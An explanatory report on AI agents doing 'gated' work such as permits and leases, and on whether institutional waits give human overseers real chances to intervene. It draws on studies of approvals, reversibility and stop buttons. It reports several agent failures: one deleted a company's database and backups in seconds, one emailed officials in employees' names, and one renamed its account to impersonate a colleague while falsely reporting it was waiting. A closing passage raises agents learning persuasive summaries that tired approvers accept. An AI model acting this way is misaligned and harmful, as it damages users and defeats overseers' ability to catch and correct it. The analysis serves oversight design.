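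Plan review is harder to speed up. Reviewers agreed with CivCheck on about 92% of 1,262 checks across 57 applications. But in 6.4% of the checks, an average of 1.4 per application, CivCheck passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected, which is enough to cause another round of review. An average of six teams review each application in parallel, so fixing one team's objections early saves no time unless that team would have been the slowest.

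Seattle recommended a live trial of the intake checks only. By June 2026 it was still looking into funding for such tools, according to Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026). The same article credits CivCheck with about 50% fewer days in intake review and 35% fewer correction cycles. These numbers are close to the 47% and 31% reductions Seattle calculated for intake, so they may be the same projection rather than a separate result.

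English councils have used a different tool, Google DeepMind's PlanAssist, on live applications. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that it cut assessment times by up to 58% for householder applications, which people file to extend or alter their homes. Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, says the figure refers to planning officers' time at three councils, and that another 12 authorities will get the tool.

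This is better evidence than Seattle's because officers were doing real work. But "up to" gives the best case, and the company is reporting on its own product. The saving is also in officers' time, which is different from the applicant's wait. If an officer spends five hours on an application that takes eight weeks, a 58% saving is about three hours. Applicants gain much more if the council uses those hours to clear a backlog. An officer who needs 42% of the time per case can handle 2.4 times as many cases, which would nearly eliminate most queues.

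A council could instead employ fewer officers. Denver's planning department cut 59 posts for 2026, leaving 251, at about the time the city introduced CivCheck, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits*. If everyone had handled the same number of cases, the remaining staff would each have to handle 24% more to keep up.

Comparing waits before and after a city adopts AI can mislead, because other reforms can shorten them too. Between 2023 and the arrival of CivCheck, Denver cut the time it holds applications for single-family houses and duplexes by about 45%. Its reforms included a dedicated permitting office and a 180-day limit for decisions, with a refund of up to $10,000 in fees if the city misses the limit. Pittsburgh's waits also seem to have shortened after its mayor promised to streamline permits (Hollie 2026, *From ‘screaming into the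 void’ to quicker turnarounds*), but it is unclear how much AI contributed, if at all.

Permitting times for new housing rose steadily between 2000 and 2025 in records from 60 US cities, according to D'Amico, Soltas and Wang's *Where Is Housing Slow to Build, And Is It Getting Slower?* (2026). A forecaster who keeps waits at today's level is therefore assuming that this 25-year trend will stop. An AI tool could be useful without shortening waits if they would otherwise have grown.

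Differences between cities suggest that permit offices could be much faster without new technology. A 20-unit apartment building takes an average of 4.6 years to complete in cities like Los Angeles and New York, and two years in cities like Phoenix and Raleigh. D'Amico and colleagues attribute 30–43% of the difference between the slowest and fastest cities to permits rather than construction.

US federal agencies are adopting AI quickly, but the published counts don't measure how long people wait. FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total. A few large agencies account for much of the use, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The IRS's uses include voice bots that answer routine questions and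 models that help choose which returns to audit. The voice bots might shorten some waits, but taxpayers chosen for an audit then have to wait for its result.

Permits are probably a favourable case for AI, because incomplete paperwork causes much of the delay. Drug regulators, procurement offices and benefits agencies may have other bottlenecks, so forecasts for them shouldn't use Seattle's percentages.

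### More papers than reviewers

The best evidence of clogging comes from academic conferences. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or more without limits. They allowed each author only five papers, but STOC still lists 1,665 submissions. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

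STOC attributes the problem to AI tools that let people solve important open problems without understanding them. AI has recently solved several famous problems in the field, so some of the additional papers may be very good, but the organisers expect many more mediocre ones.

The total may slightly overstate the reviewers' work, because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors don't upload a video by 16 November. If all 1,665 stayed in, the committee's 99 members would have about 17 papers each, compared with about eight each for 800 papers. The code reviewers at the software company that asked for twice as many changes had a similar increase.

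Conferences answer on a fixed date, so they don't clog in the same way as permit offices. STOC's 2027 deadline was 2 November and authors get their answers on 1 February, according to the conference, so the wait is 91 days however many people submit. When a conference is overloaded, each paper instead gets less attention or is less likely to be accepted. The STOC figures show that submissions can double in a year. If the conference accepted as many papers as before, each paper's chance would then fall by about half, and many of the rejected papers would go to the next conference and add to its load.

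Submissions to a building department are unlikely to grow as fast. Writing is most of the work of producing a theory paper, so AI can greatly reduce the total effort. A café owner also has to pay for rent, builders and an espresso machine, and few people will open a café because the permit application has become $700 cheaper. The risk of overload is greatest where preparing the submission is nearly all the work, as with job applications, public comments, complaints and requests for quotes.

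Planning objections also belong in that group, so AI could slow the café's permit even if no more cafés apply. A neighbour who would once have spent an evening on a letter could ask an agent to write it, along with a detailed response to the noise survey.

Some tactics that help one agent could slow everybody down. Writing to five suppliers and taking the first good answer makes sense for one café. If every café does it, each supplier gets five times as many requests for the same number of sales. The supplier will probably answer a smaller fraction of those requests, much as the Yahoo users with more email replied to a smaller fraction of it.

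### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

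Checking uses up some of the time that AI saves. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters. A mathematician might only have to read a proof, but a biologist may have to run an experiment.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that Codreanu expects faster progress in fields where researchers can test their ideas on a computer. This is much the same as the distinction between self-contained and gated tasks. Laboratory robots only partly close the gap, since James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly automate some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder.

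The survey is only weak evidence about institutions, because a scientist's untested ideas may be waiting for the scientist's own laboratory, with no counterparty involved. It also relies on scientists' own reports. Hall notes that it recruited them through online panels, which may have too many frequent AI users.

A longer list of ideas won't delay important work either, as long as the scientist still tests the best one first. But if AI adds weak ideas that look as good as the strong ones, the scientist will spend more time choosing, or test the wrong ones. Codreanu told Gamble that the study hadn't measured the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so good but risky ideas could wait longest.

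### Better agencies or busier ones

Institutions could also handle cases faster without making better decisions. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and the economist James Broughel disagree about how likely that is. Broughel's *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) responds to an essay by Caputo, and Caputo added a short reply.

Caputo defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". Like Farrell and Shalizi, he expects it to survive powerful AI, and he thinks it may grow. He argues that everything agencies do now tends to take too long and cost too much, but that AI could make them better at all four functions and make their reasoning easier for outsiders to examine.

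Broughel objects that this leaves out incentives. If officials have no reason to decide differently, AI may only help them write more convincing justifications for what they were going to do anyway. He expects agencies to become more active without becoming more effective, unless larger institutional reforms come with the technology.

His main example is how US agencies make rules. An agency has to invite public comments on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores a significant one. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 federal programme offices, almost all said comments had led to at least some substantive changes.

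A detailed comment used to take expertise and perhaps a lawyer's time, so it was a sign that the writer had something at stake and knew the subject. AI lets anyone write an expert-sounding comment with little effort. Broughel compares this to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay much for any, so owners of good cars stop selling.

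As an invented example, suppose an official can read 200 comments and receives 200, half of them from people with useful knowledge. The official reads all 100 useful ones. If AI adds 1,800 that look just as good, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten of those 100. Someone who spends 20 hours on a careful comment now has a one-in-ten chance of having it read, and may not write another.

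Fake comments were flooding regulators before generative AI. Broughel cites an investigation by New York's attorney general, which found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated. Simple software was evidently enough to produce large numbers of comments, but AI makes it harder to tell the useless ones from the useful ones.

In his reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks very capable AI might help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies' decisions directly. He considers it an open question whether they will.

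Broughel's argument is stronger for rulemaking than for permits. People can disagree for years about whether a rule was good, but a city can easily measure how many days a permit takes and reward staff for being quick. Denver's fee refund is an incentive of that kind. Caputo's remedy could also slow some approvals, because a planning office may spend longer on each decision to protect itself if neighbours' agents can search every approval for grounds to appeal. Neither Broughel nor Caputo estimates waiting times, so their exchange can only help a forecaster choose what to watch for.

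### When both sides use agents

If the landlord and the café's owner both have agents, the agents can negotiate a lease much faster. Suppose a lease takes ten messages and each takes two days to answer, or 20 days in all. Two agents could exchange the ten messages in minutes. If the owner and then the landlord each took two days to approve the final terms, the lease would be ready in about four days. The owner would also have fewer pauses in which to step in.

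That saving comes entirely from slow replies. A landlord who wants to wait for a richer tenant can still tell the agent to wait. The landlord's agent could also negotiate with 30 tenants as easily as with three, which would reduce each tenant's average chance of getting the lease from 33% to 3%. A fair test of agents on both sides would have to record how many negotiations fail as well as how long the successful ones take.

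Broughel and Caputo both reject the hope that agents could go further and replace shared rules with private bargains. Broughel attributes this idea to Séb Krier and others. Under such a system, the café's agent might settle the noise question with each neighbour's agent instead of applying to the city. If 50 neighbours all had to agree, and each had an independent 98% chance of doing so, the café would get unanimous consent only 36% of the time. Paying the last few might help, but it would give every neighbour a reason to hold out. A permit office avoids this problem because it can approve the café over somebody's objection.

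### Caps, fees and identity checks

Institutions that receive too many submissions have started to limit them. Besides STOC's cap of five papers, ICLR allows 20 per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in its field.

A cap on submissions per person doesn't limit how many people submit. In principle, 333 people working alone could have sent STOC its 1,665 papers without breaking the limit. ICLR's rule for newcomers partly addresses this. Caps also depend on knowing who the authors are, since otherwise one person could submit under several names.

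Identity checks can add to the wait. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) warn authors without an institutional affiliation that verifying their accounts on the submission website may take a couple of weeks. FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. An independent researcher without a verified account may therefore miss the deadline even if an agent helps them finish the paper the day before.

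STOC also asks for evidence that a person understands the work. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video presented by an author who is visible on screen, and the presentation may not be generated by AI. STOC warns that reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This is a sensible response to the problem Broughel describes, because a good paper is no longer reliable evidence that its author understands the work. But it also puts human work back into a task that AI had almost automated, as a city would if it made café owners explain their own fire exits over video.

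Fees especially discourage speculative applications. A $50 fee hardly matters to an owner who pays $6,000 a month in rent and files one application, but an agent that applied for 100 possible premises would run up $5,000 in fees. However, a fee high enough to stop a well-funded chain could also stop someone opening a first café with borrowed money.

Institutions can also use AI to increase their own capacity. STOC offered authors automated feedback on their papers for 2026, and it lets its 2027 reviewers use language models to support their judgment. Feige (2026) argues in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI tools can make reviewing both faster and better. The organisers of FOCS, another theory conference, are still deciding what to change. The *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, is open for proposals until 4 January 2027.

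A forecaster can often tell whether waits at a particular office will get longer or shorter by comparing the number of applications it receives with the number it decides. If it receives 60 a week and decides 50, new applicants will wait longer than the published median, because the median covers only cases the office has already decided.

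## Whether waits give overseers more chances to intervene

The waits that delay the café also give its owner time to check what the agent has done, because the agent may do nothing for weeks while it waits for a landlord and a licensing office. An agent on a self-contained task may finish before anybody looks at its work.

On one view, waits make gated work fairly safe to delegate, because each one gives the owner a chance to read what the agent sent, correct its plans or switch it off. The owner doesn't have to set up these waits, and the agent can't skip them by working faster.

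The opposing view is that the checkpoints come at the wrong times. Agents do harm during bursts of work between waits, which may last only minutes, and a company may run thousands of agents at once. The outside office also reviews only the matters it is responsible for, not the agent's aims. For example, a health department may approve a café with 60 seats without asking whether the owner wanted 20.

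### Three intervention points, not 60

Suppose an agent completes a project in four 30-minute bursts of 50 actions each. Between bursts, it waits 10, 20 and 30 days for replies. The owner looks at the agent's work once a day. These numbers are invented.

The project lasts 60 days and two hours, so the owner looks about 60 times. But the agent does nothing during a wait, so the owner sees something new only on the first look in each wait. This gives the owner three intervention points. A later look could still be useful if something else had changed, such as the owner's budget. No wait follows the fourth burst, so the owner will probably see the last 50 actions only after the project is over.

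If an overseer looks every *d* days, at times unrelated to the agent's schedule, the expected number of waits that include a look is

$$E = \sum_i \min\left(1, \frac{w_i}{d}\right)$$

where *w* is the length of each wait in days.

| Time for replies | Length of project | Expected looks before it ends | Expected waits that include a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 2 hours | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 minutes each | 2.5 hours | 0.10 | 0.02 |
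| 10, 20 and 30 days | 60 days | 60 | 3 |

Without gates, an owner who checks once a day has an 8% chance of looking before the work is finished. If the counterparties' own agents replied within ten minutes, the chance would be 10%, so the pauses would give the owner little extra opportunity to intervene.

Longer waits don't help much either. If every office took twice as long, the owner would have more time for each decision but still only three chances to intervene. An alert whenever the agent stops would help more. An owner who responded to alerts within five minutes could step in even during a ten-minute pause, with five minutes left to read roughly 50 actions.

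The calculation also assumes that the agent handles one gate at a time. In the earlier example of serving wine at pavement tables, filing all three applications at once cut the agent's expected total from 63 days to 32. But the agent would then send all three before the owner first looked at its work. If it had the wrong opening hours, the owner could no longer catch the mistake in one application before the agent repeated it in the other two.

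### Reviewing 10,000 projects

Suppose a company has 10,000 of these projects under way, with their starting dates spread evenly. If each pauses three times in 60 days, there would be 500 pauses a day. Reviewing each pause for ten minutes would take 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. A ten-minute review of 50 actions also allows only 12 seconds per action.

Each project needs half an hour of review, which would cost about $72 at the engineer's rate that Kwa and colleagues used. That is little compared with a café's rent, but a lot to spend on reviewing an agent that collects quotes for napkins.

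Long waits make the reviewers' work easier to schedule. If all 10,000 projects started on the same day, they would all reach their first pause within the hour, and reviewing them would take nearly 1,700 hours. If replies took ten days, 21 reviewers could finish in that time. If replies took ten minutes, it would be impractical to hire enough reviewers to finish in time.

### Harm within a burst

In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the entire production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task and reports that it caused a 30-hour outage. The company's founder said that a single call to its cloud provider had deleted both, according to Computing's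 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Someone who checks once a day has about a one in 10,000 chance of checking during a particular nine-second period. A wait afterwards might have prevented a second mistake, but it wouldn't have restored the data. Asking a person to confirm the deletion could have prevented the first mistake, and backups that the agent couldn't reach would have made it much less serious.

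This wasn't gated work, but an agent on a gated task can do similar things between waits. The café's agent could pay a deposit on the wrong premises in seconds. Mona's reported emails to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in employees' names are another example, because an overseer can't unsend an email, however long the department takes to reply.

The counterparty may not catch the mistake either, as Mona's 6,000 napkins showed. A gate is a useful second check only where the counterparty and the owner worry about the same thing, such as a blocked fire exit.

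### 98 actions, two of which changed anything outside

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent paused many times and an overseer could still easily have missed the problem. The agent, which used Amazon's Nova Pro model, was working in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server.

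The agent was logged into the company's chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Alex Turner in the directory. It then wrote "Hi Alex" to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and asked him for the address. After that, it reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions, the agent had copied no code and its account was still renamed.

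Of the 98 actions, only setting the new account name and messaging the wrong person changed anything outside the agent. An overseer who checked the agent's status during the wait would have read that it was waiting for Alex Turner, just as if everything had gone well. To discover the mistake, the overseer would have had to open the message and check who received it.

A good summary could make such a review much quicker. Reading 98 actions at 12 seconds each takes about 20 minutes, while reading a list of the two outside changes takes less than a minute. The list should come from the chat system's own records, because the agent was wrong about having written to Alex and could repeat that error in its own list.

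*Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines a silent failure as an action that appears to succeed, so that neither the agent nor a later check flags the error and it spreads into later steps. When a task has to wait for an institution or another person, a silent failure can go unnoticed for as long as the wait lasts. If an agent sends the kitchen plans to the wrong department, six weeks of silence will look normal to an owner who expects a six-week wait.

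Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, using Claude to read and annotate each one. In most of the sample, the mistake that led to the failure came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. If the 200-action project followed this pattern, the agent would make its mistake at around action 36, in the first burst, and the failure would show at around action 170, in the last burst, after all three waits.

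That supports the view that waits are useful checkpoints, provided that the overseer looks at the right evidence. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Claude judged that human review could have caught the problem in 31 of the 95 runs, and that an independent AI judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 70. These are judgments about old records, and nobody reran the tasks with a reviewer. All the runs were question-answering or programming tasks in closed test environments, so they can't show how much damage an uncorrected mistake does to outsiders.

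### What an overseer needs besides time

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that effective overseers need causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A wait helps with some of these much more than others.

| Condition | What the café's owner needs | Does a wait help? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to stop the agent and withdraw what it sent | Only if the action can still be undone |
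| Epistemic access | Accurate records, and knowledge of the possible remedies | Yes, if the records exist |
| Self-control | Enough attention and freedom to make a decision | Yes, because the owner can pick a quiet hour |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to do the job properly | No |

For epistemic access, overseers need to know what the agent did, which interventions are possible, and what would follow from them (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). The owner may see that the agent has applied for the wrong number of seats but not know whether withdrawing the application would lose the café's place in the queue.

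Overseers may also lack the authority to intervene. An employee might read everything the agent sends but need a manager's permission to close its email account. If the manager is away for a week, a two-day wait is too short to get that permission.

### A permit application and a signed lease

Whether an overseer can still fix a mistake depends heavily on what the agent has done. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly: somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

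| | Draft application | Application under review | Signed five-year lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has the earlier version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owner can undo it alone | Yes | Sometimes, by withdrawing it | No, the landlord has to agree |
| No outsider has seen it | Yes | No | No |
| Likely cost of a mistake | A few minutes | A fee and a place in the queue | Up to $360,000 in rent |

The last figure is five years at $6,000 a month, though a landlord might settle for less. By the strict test, the owner can undo only the draft. But withdrawing the application would usually come close enough to undoing it, so the owner can still intervene effectively during the weeks it is under review. After the lease is signed, a wait mainly helps the owner correct what the agent does next.

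*Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly distinguishes actions an agent can compensate for from those it can't reverse. A cancellation message can compensate for a mistaken notice, but nothing comparable exists for a completed financial settlement. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), payments and sent messages often have "no literal undo" because the agent doesn't own what it has changed.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent believes, which a developer can always roll back, from the state of the outside world, which a developer can only partly roll back. The owner could delete the agent's memory of offering the landlord $7,000 a month, but the landlord would still have the offer. Restoring the agent often doesn't fix its mistakes either. Claude judged that restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the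 plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

Undoing an action can also get harder during a wait, because other people start to rely on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a file and then adding a later edit by somebody else. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work. A merge program removed only the agent's change if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for somebody to sort out. The café's owner could have the same problem if the builder orders an oven to fit the wrong plans while the health department is still reading them. Overseers would therefore do better to look on the first day of a 30-day wait than on the last.

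It isn't always obvious which actions an agent can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels that sort 536 agent tools into five classes by how hard their effects are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest class, for actions such as reading, and 115 of the remaining 203 in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were more severe. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an outsider seeing the change and who can reverse it.

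### Reviewing before the agent sends anything

If an action is hard to undo, the owner should review it before the agent takes it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, write that a checkpoint after a payment or a delivered message "records consent too late". They recommend checkpoints before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when the action affects people other than the user.

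Developers publish much less about these checkpoints than about monitoring. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents on agents, mostly research papers. Thirty-seven clearly described how the system records an agent's actions, but only six clearly described where its checkpoints were, and only two described how to recover from mistakes. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

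An owner can review an agent's emails, forms and payments in time by having the agent put them in an outbox, where they stay until the owner releases them. Wang and colleagues note that holding back outside effects like this removes the need to undo them.

Holding an agent's results for approval takes time, but gated work can absorb the delay. If the owner opens the outbox once a day and approves the results of each burst, each of the four approvals in the 60-day project takes half a day on average, because replies arrive at any time of day. Without gates, the agent starts its next burst as soon as the owner approves the last one, finishes half an hour later, and then waits almost a full day for the owner to open the outbox again.

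| Time for replies | Length without approvals | Length with daily approvals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 2 hours | 3.5 days | 42 times as long |
| 10 minutes each | 2.5 hours | 3.5 days | 34 times as long |
| 10, 20 and 30 days | 60 days | 62 days | 3% longer |

The waits themselves provide only three chances to intervene, all after the agent has sent something. But because the waits already make the project slow, the owner can add four approval points before the agent sends anything, and these lengthen the project by only a small fraction. This may be the best argument that slow institutions help overseers. If counterparties began to reply in minutes, the same approvals would take up nearly all of the project's calendar time, and many owners would probably drop them.

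Approving every risky action separately would be much more work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted 1,904 points where the agent would have had to ask, or about 1.6 per run. The runs averaged seven actions. At the same rate, a 200-action project would need 43 approvals, and the company with 10,000 projects would get more than 7,000 requests a day. Reviewing one outbox per burst would reduce that to about 670 reviews a day, although some would contain many items.

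Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that approval requests can be too frequent, too technical, or too late to affect the decision that matters. They add that tests of Magentic-UI, a research system that asks for such approvals, don't show whether the approach keeps working over long periods or with many tasks. The company could reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for actions that would be expensive to reverse. The agent could then ask suppliers for quotes freely but would need a signature for the lease.

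### Why speed and scale weaken stop buttons

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that a stop button will be much use to an overseer who has missed every other chance to intervene. They argue that people will struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when many agents interact. An automatic kill switch requires somebody to decide in advance which events should trigger it, and this is often impossible when an agent meets new situations. Rolling the agent back requires a safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

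Their main example is the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let an overseer halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues think this wrongly assumes that people can understand in real time what an agent is doing and that halting or reversing it is technically feasible. They also find that the Act only weakly obliges the businesses that use these systems to carry out the oversight that providers design.

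The Act may not cover most of the café agent's work. An agent that chooses between job applicants could count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes uses that affect access to employment, but one that only files for permits probably wouldn't. The EU has also delayed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The argument about speed is strongest within a burst. In the 200-action project, the agent acts every 36 seconds, and the PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds. Speed matters much less during a 30-day wait, when the owner has time to read the records and think before deciding whether to stop the agent. Scale remains a problem even during waits, because being able to stop any of 10,000 projects helps only if somebody knows which ones to stop.

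Choosing triggers in advance may be easier for gated work than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest. A developer can tell the system to stop before it signs anything, spends more than $500 or writes to a new counterparty. But these triggers would probably have missed the problem with Mona's emails, which was the name in the sign-off.

A long wait also creates a risk, because the agent usually keeps its permissions throughout. The agent in the example works for two hours but may have access to the owner's email and bank account for 60 days. Zhu and Cai argue that lasting permissions need spending limits, conditions for renewal and a way to revoke them. The owner could suspend the agent's access during each wait and use ordinary software to check for the reply.

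An office that the agent has written to will keep working on the request after the agent is stopped. If the owner stops the agent on day 15, the health department will go on reading the plans and may send a question that nobody answers, and the deposit on the lease will still be due on Friday. To halt the project safely, somebody has to withdraw the application or take over the correspondence, and they need records that show what the agent has promised.

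## How people use the chances they get

An overseer can have enough time, information and authority to stop an agent and still approve everything without reading it. An owner who does that gains little from three intervention points in 60 days. Most of the evidence on what overseers do comes from programmers, who were the first large group to use agents.

### How programmers supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, from agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's models. They saw each call separately, so they couldn't tell what the agent did next. Claude classified the records because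 privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median turn in Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Turn length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes in October 2025, over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
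| Tool calls with a person involved in some way | 73% |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition contributed. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users joined and people returned from their holidays.

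Experienced users choose full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking first, more often than beginners do. They also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They are also unusually heavy users. Everyone in this part of the study had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

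Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% were because it was slow or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help. If those shares hold for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in only about 3% of turns. The study doesn't show how many mistakes users missed, so a higher interruption rate doesn't prove better oversight.

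Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops give users chances to intervene that they didn't have to plan, but an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake has no reason to stop.

### Why coding data may mislead about permits

Agents take many actions between one human message and the next, so the chance that at least one is irreversible is higher than the one-in-125 rate for a single action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a newer study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found an average of around ten actions per message and sometimes more than 100. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be 8% over ten actions and 55% over 100.

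Gated work probably has a higher rate than 0.8%, because each gate requires a message to an outsider. The 60-day project from the previous section has three gates and 200 actions, so at least 1.5% of its actions reach an outsider. The 0.8% figure comes from a sample in which nearly half of the tool calls were software engineering. Counting calls also gives extra weight to jobs with long strings of file edits, which a programmer can usually undo.

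Software is also unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. This makes it safer to let the agent continue and easier to notice when to stop it. Anthropic warns that people may take longer to adopt this style of supervision in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Kitchen plans are also hard to check, since the owner can't test whether the health department will approve them.

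A programmer is often at the keyboard during a 45-second turn, while the café's owner may hand over the permit forms and think about something else for a month. Anthropic's method would record the 60-day project as four turns of half an hour each. If the owner withdrew an application during a wait, the method wouldn't count that as an interruption, because the agent wasn't working at the time.

The newer study doesn't update the figures for auto-approval or interruptions, and it leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which are a substantial share of use. In the sessions it covers, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

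It also suggests that an intervention point is more useful to people who know the subject. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novice users ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, for instance through passing tests, compared with 15% of those with experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while other groups abandoned 5–7%. The comparison adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work, but Claude judged users' expertise from the transcripts, and experts may differ from novices in other ways.

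Expertise here means knowledge of the particular task. Someone opening their first café may know a lot about coffee but little about ventilation rules. They could have time to read an application carefully and still not see what is wrong with it.

### Too many approvals and too little to do

Asking people to approve more actions can make them worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents weaken the abilities people need for oversight. They describe two ways this happens, and both could occur in a gated task.

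Users develop *approval fatigue* when an agent asks permission for every action. The requests are nearly identical, so users stop reading them closely. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8% irreversible actions, someone who approved each action separately would see 124 reversible actions for every irreversible one.

People can also have too little to do. Those who rarely need to intervene lose *situation awareness*, their understanding of what the system is doing and why. They also get less practice at the work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operator has to take over in the hardest cases after the machine has removed the easier ones that would have kept the operator's skills fresh.

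The café's owner might approve dozens of requests in an afternoon and then hear nothing for 30 days. By the time the health department writes back, the owner may have forgotten why the agent applied for 40 seats instead of 30.

Mitchell and colleagues don't study waits of this kind. During a long wait, unlike a long shift in front of a screen, the owner can rest and do other work, so tiredness should be less of a problem. Forgetting is probably a bigger problem, and a one-page summary of past decisions would help.

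The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and some from people using chatbots to write essays, a task quite different from checking a permit. The older research on automation is stronger, though much of it concerns operators who have to react quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions. Anthropic's data offer some evidence that programmers adapt, but over hundreds of sessions. The owner of one café will go through only seven gates and then may never apply for a building permit again.

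A direct test would measure how many mistakes overseers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's work. If an owner caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 36% and 81%, so even a rough estimate requires many planted errors. In gated work, the software would also have to remove every planted error before the application went out, or the café could lose its place in the queue.

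Poor approvals could also affect later models. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that agents trained this way will learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. Slow gates could make this worse. The owner approves the work the same day, but the office takes eight weeks to decide, so a developer in a hurry would have far more approvals than decisions to train on.

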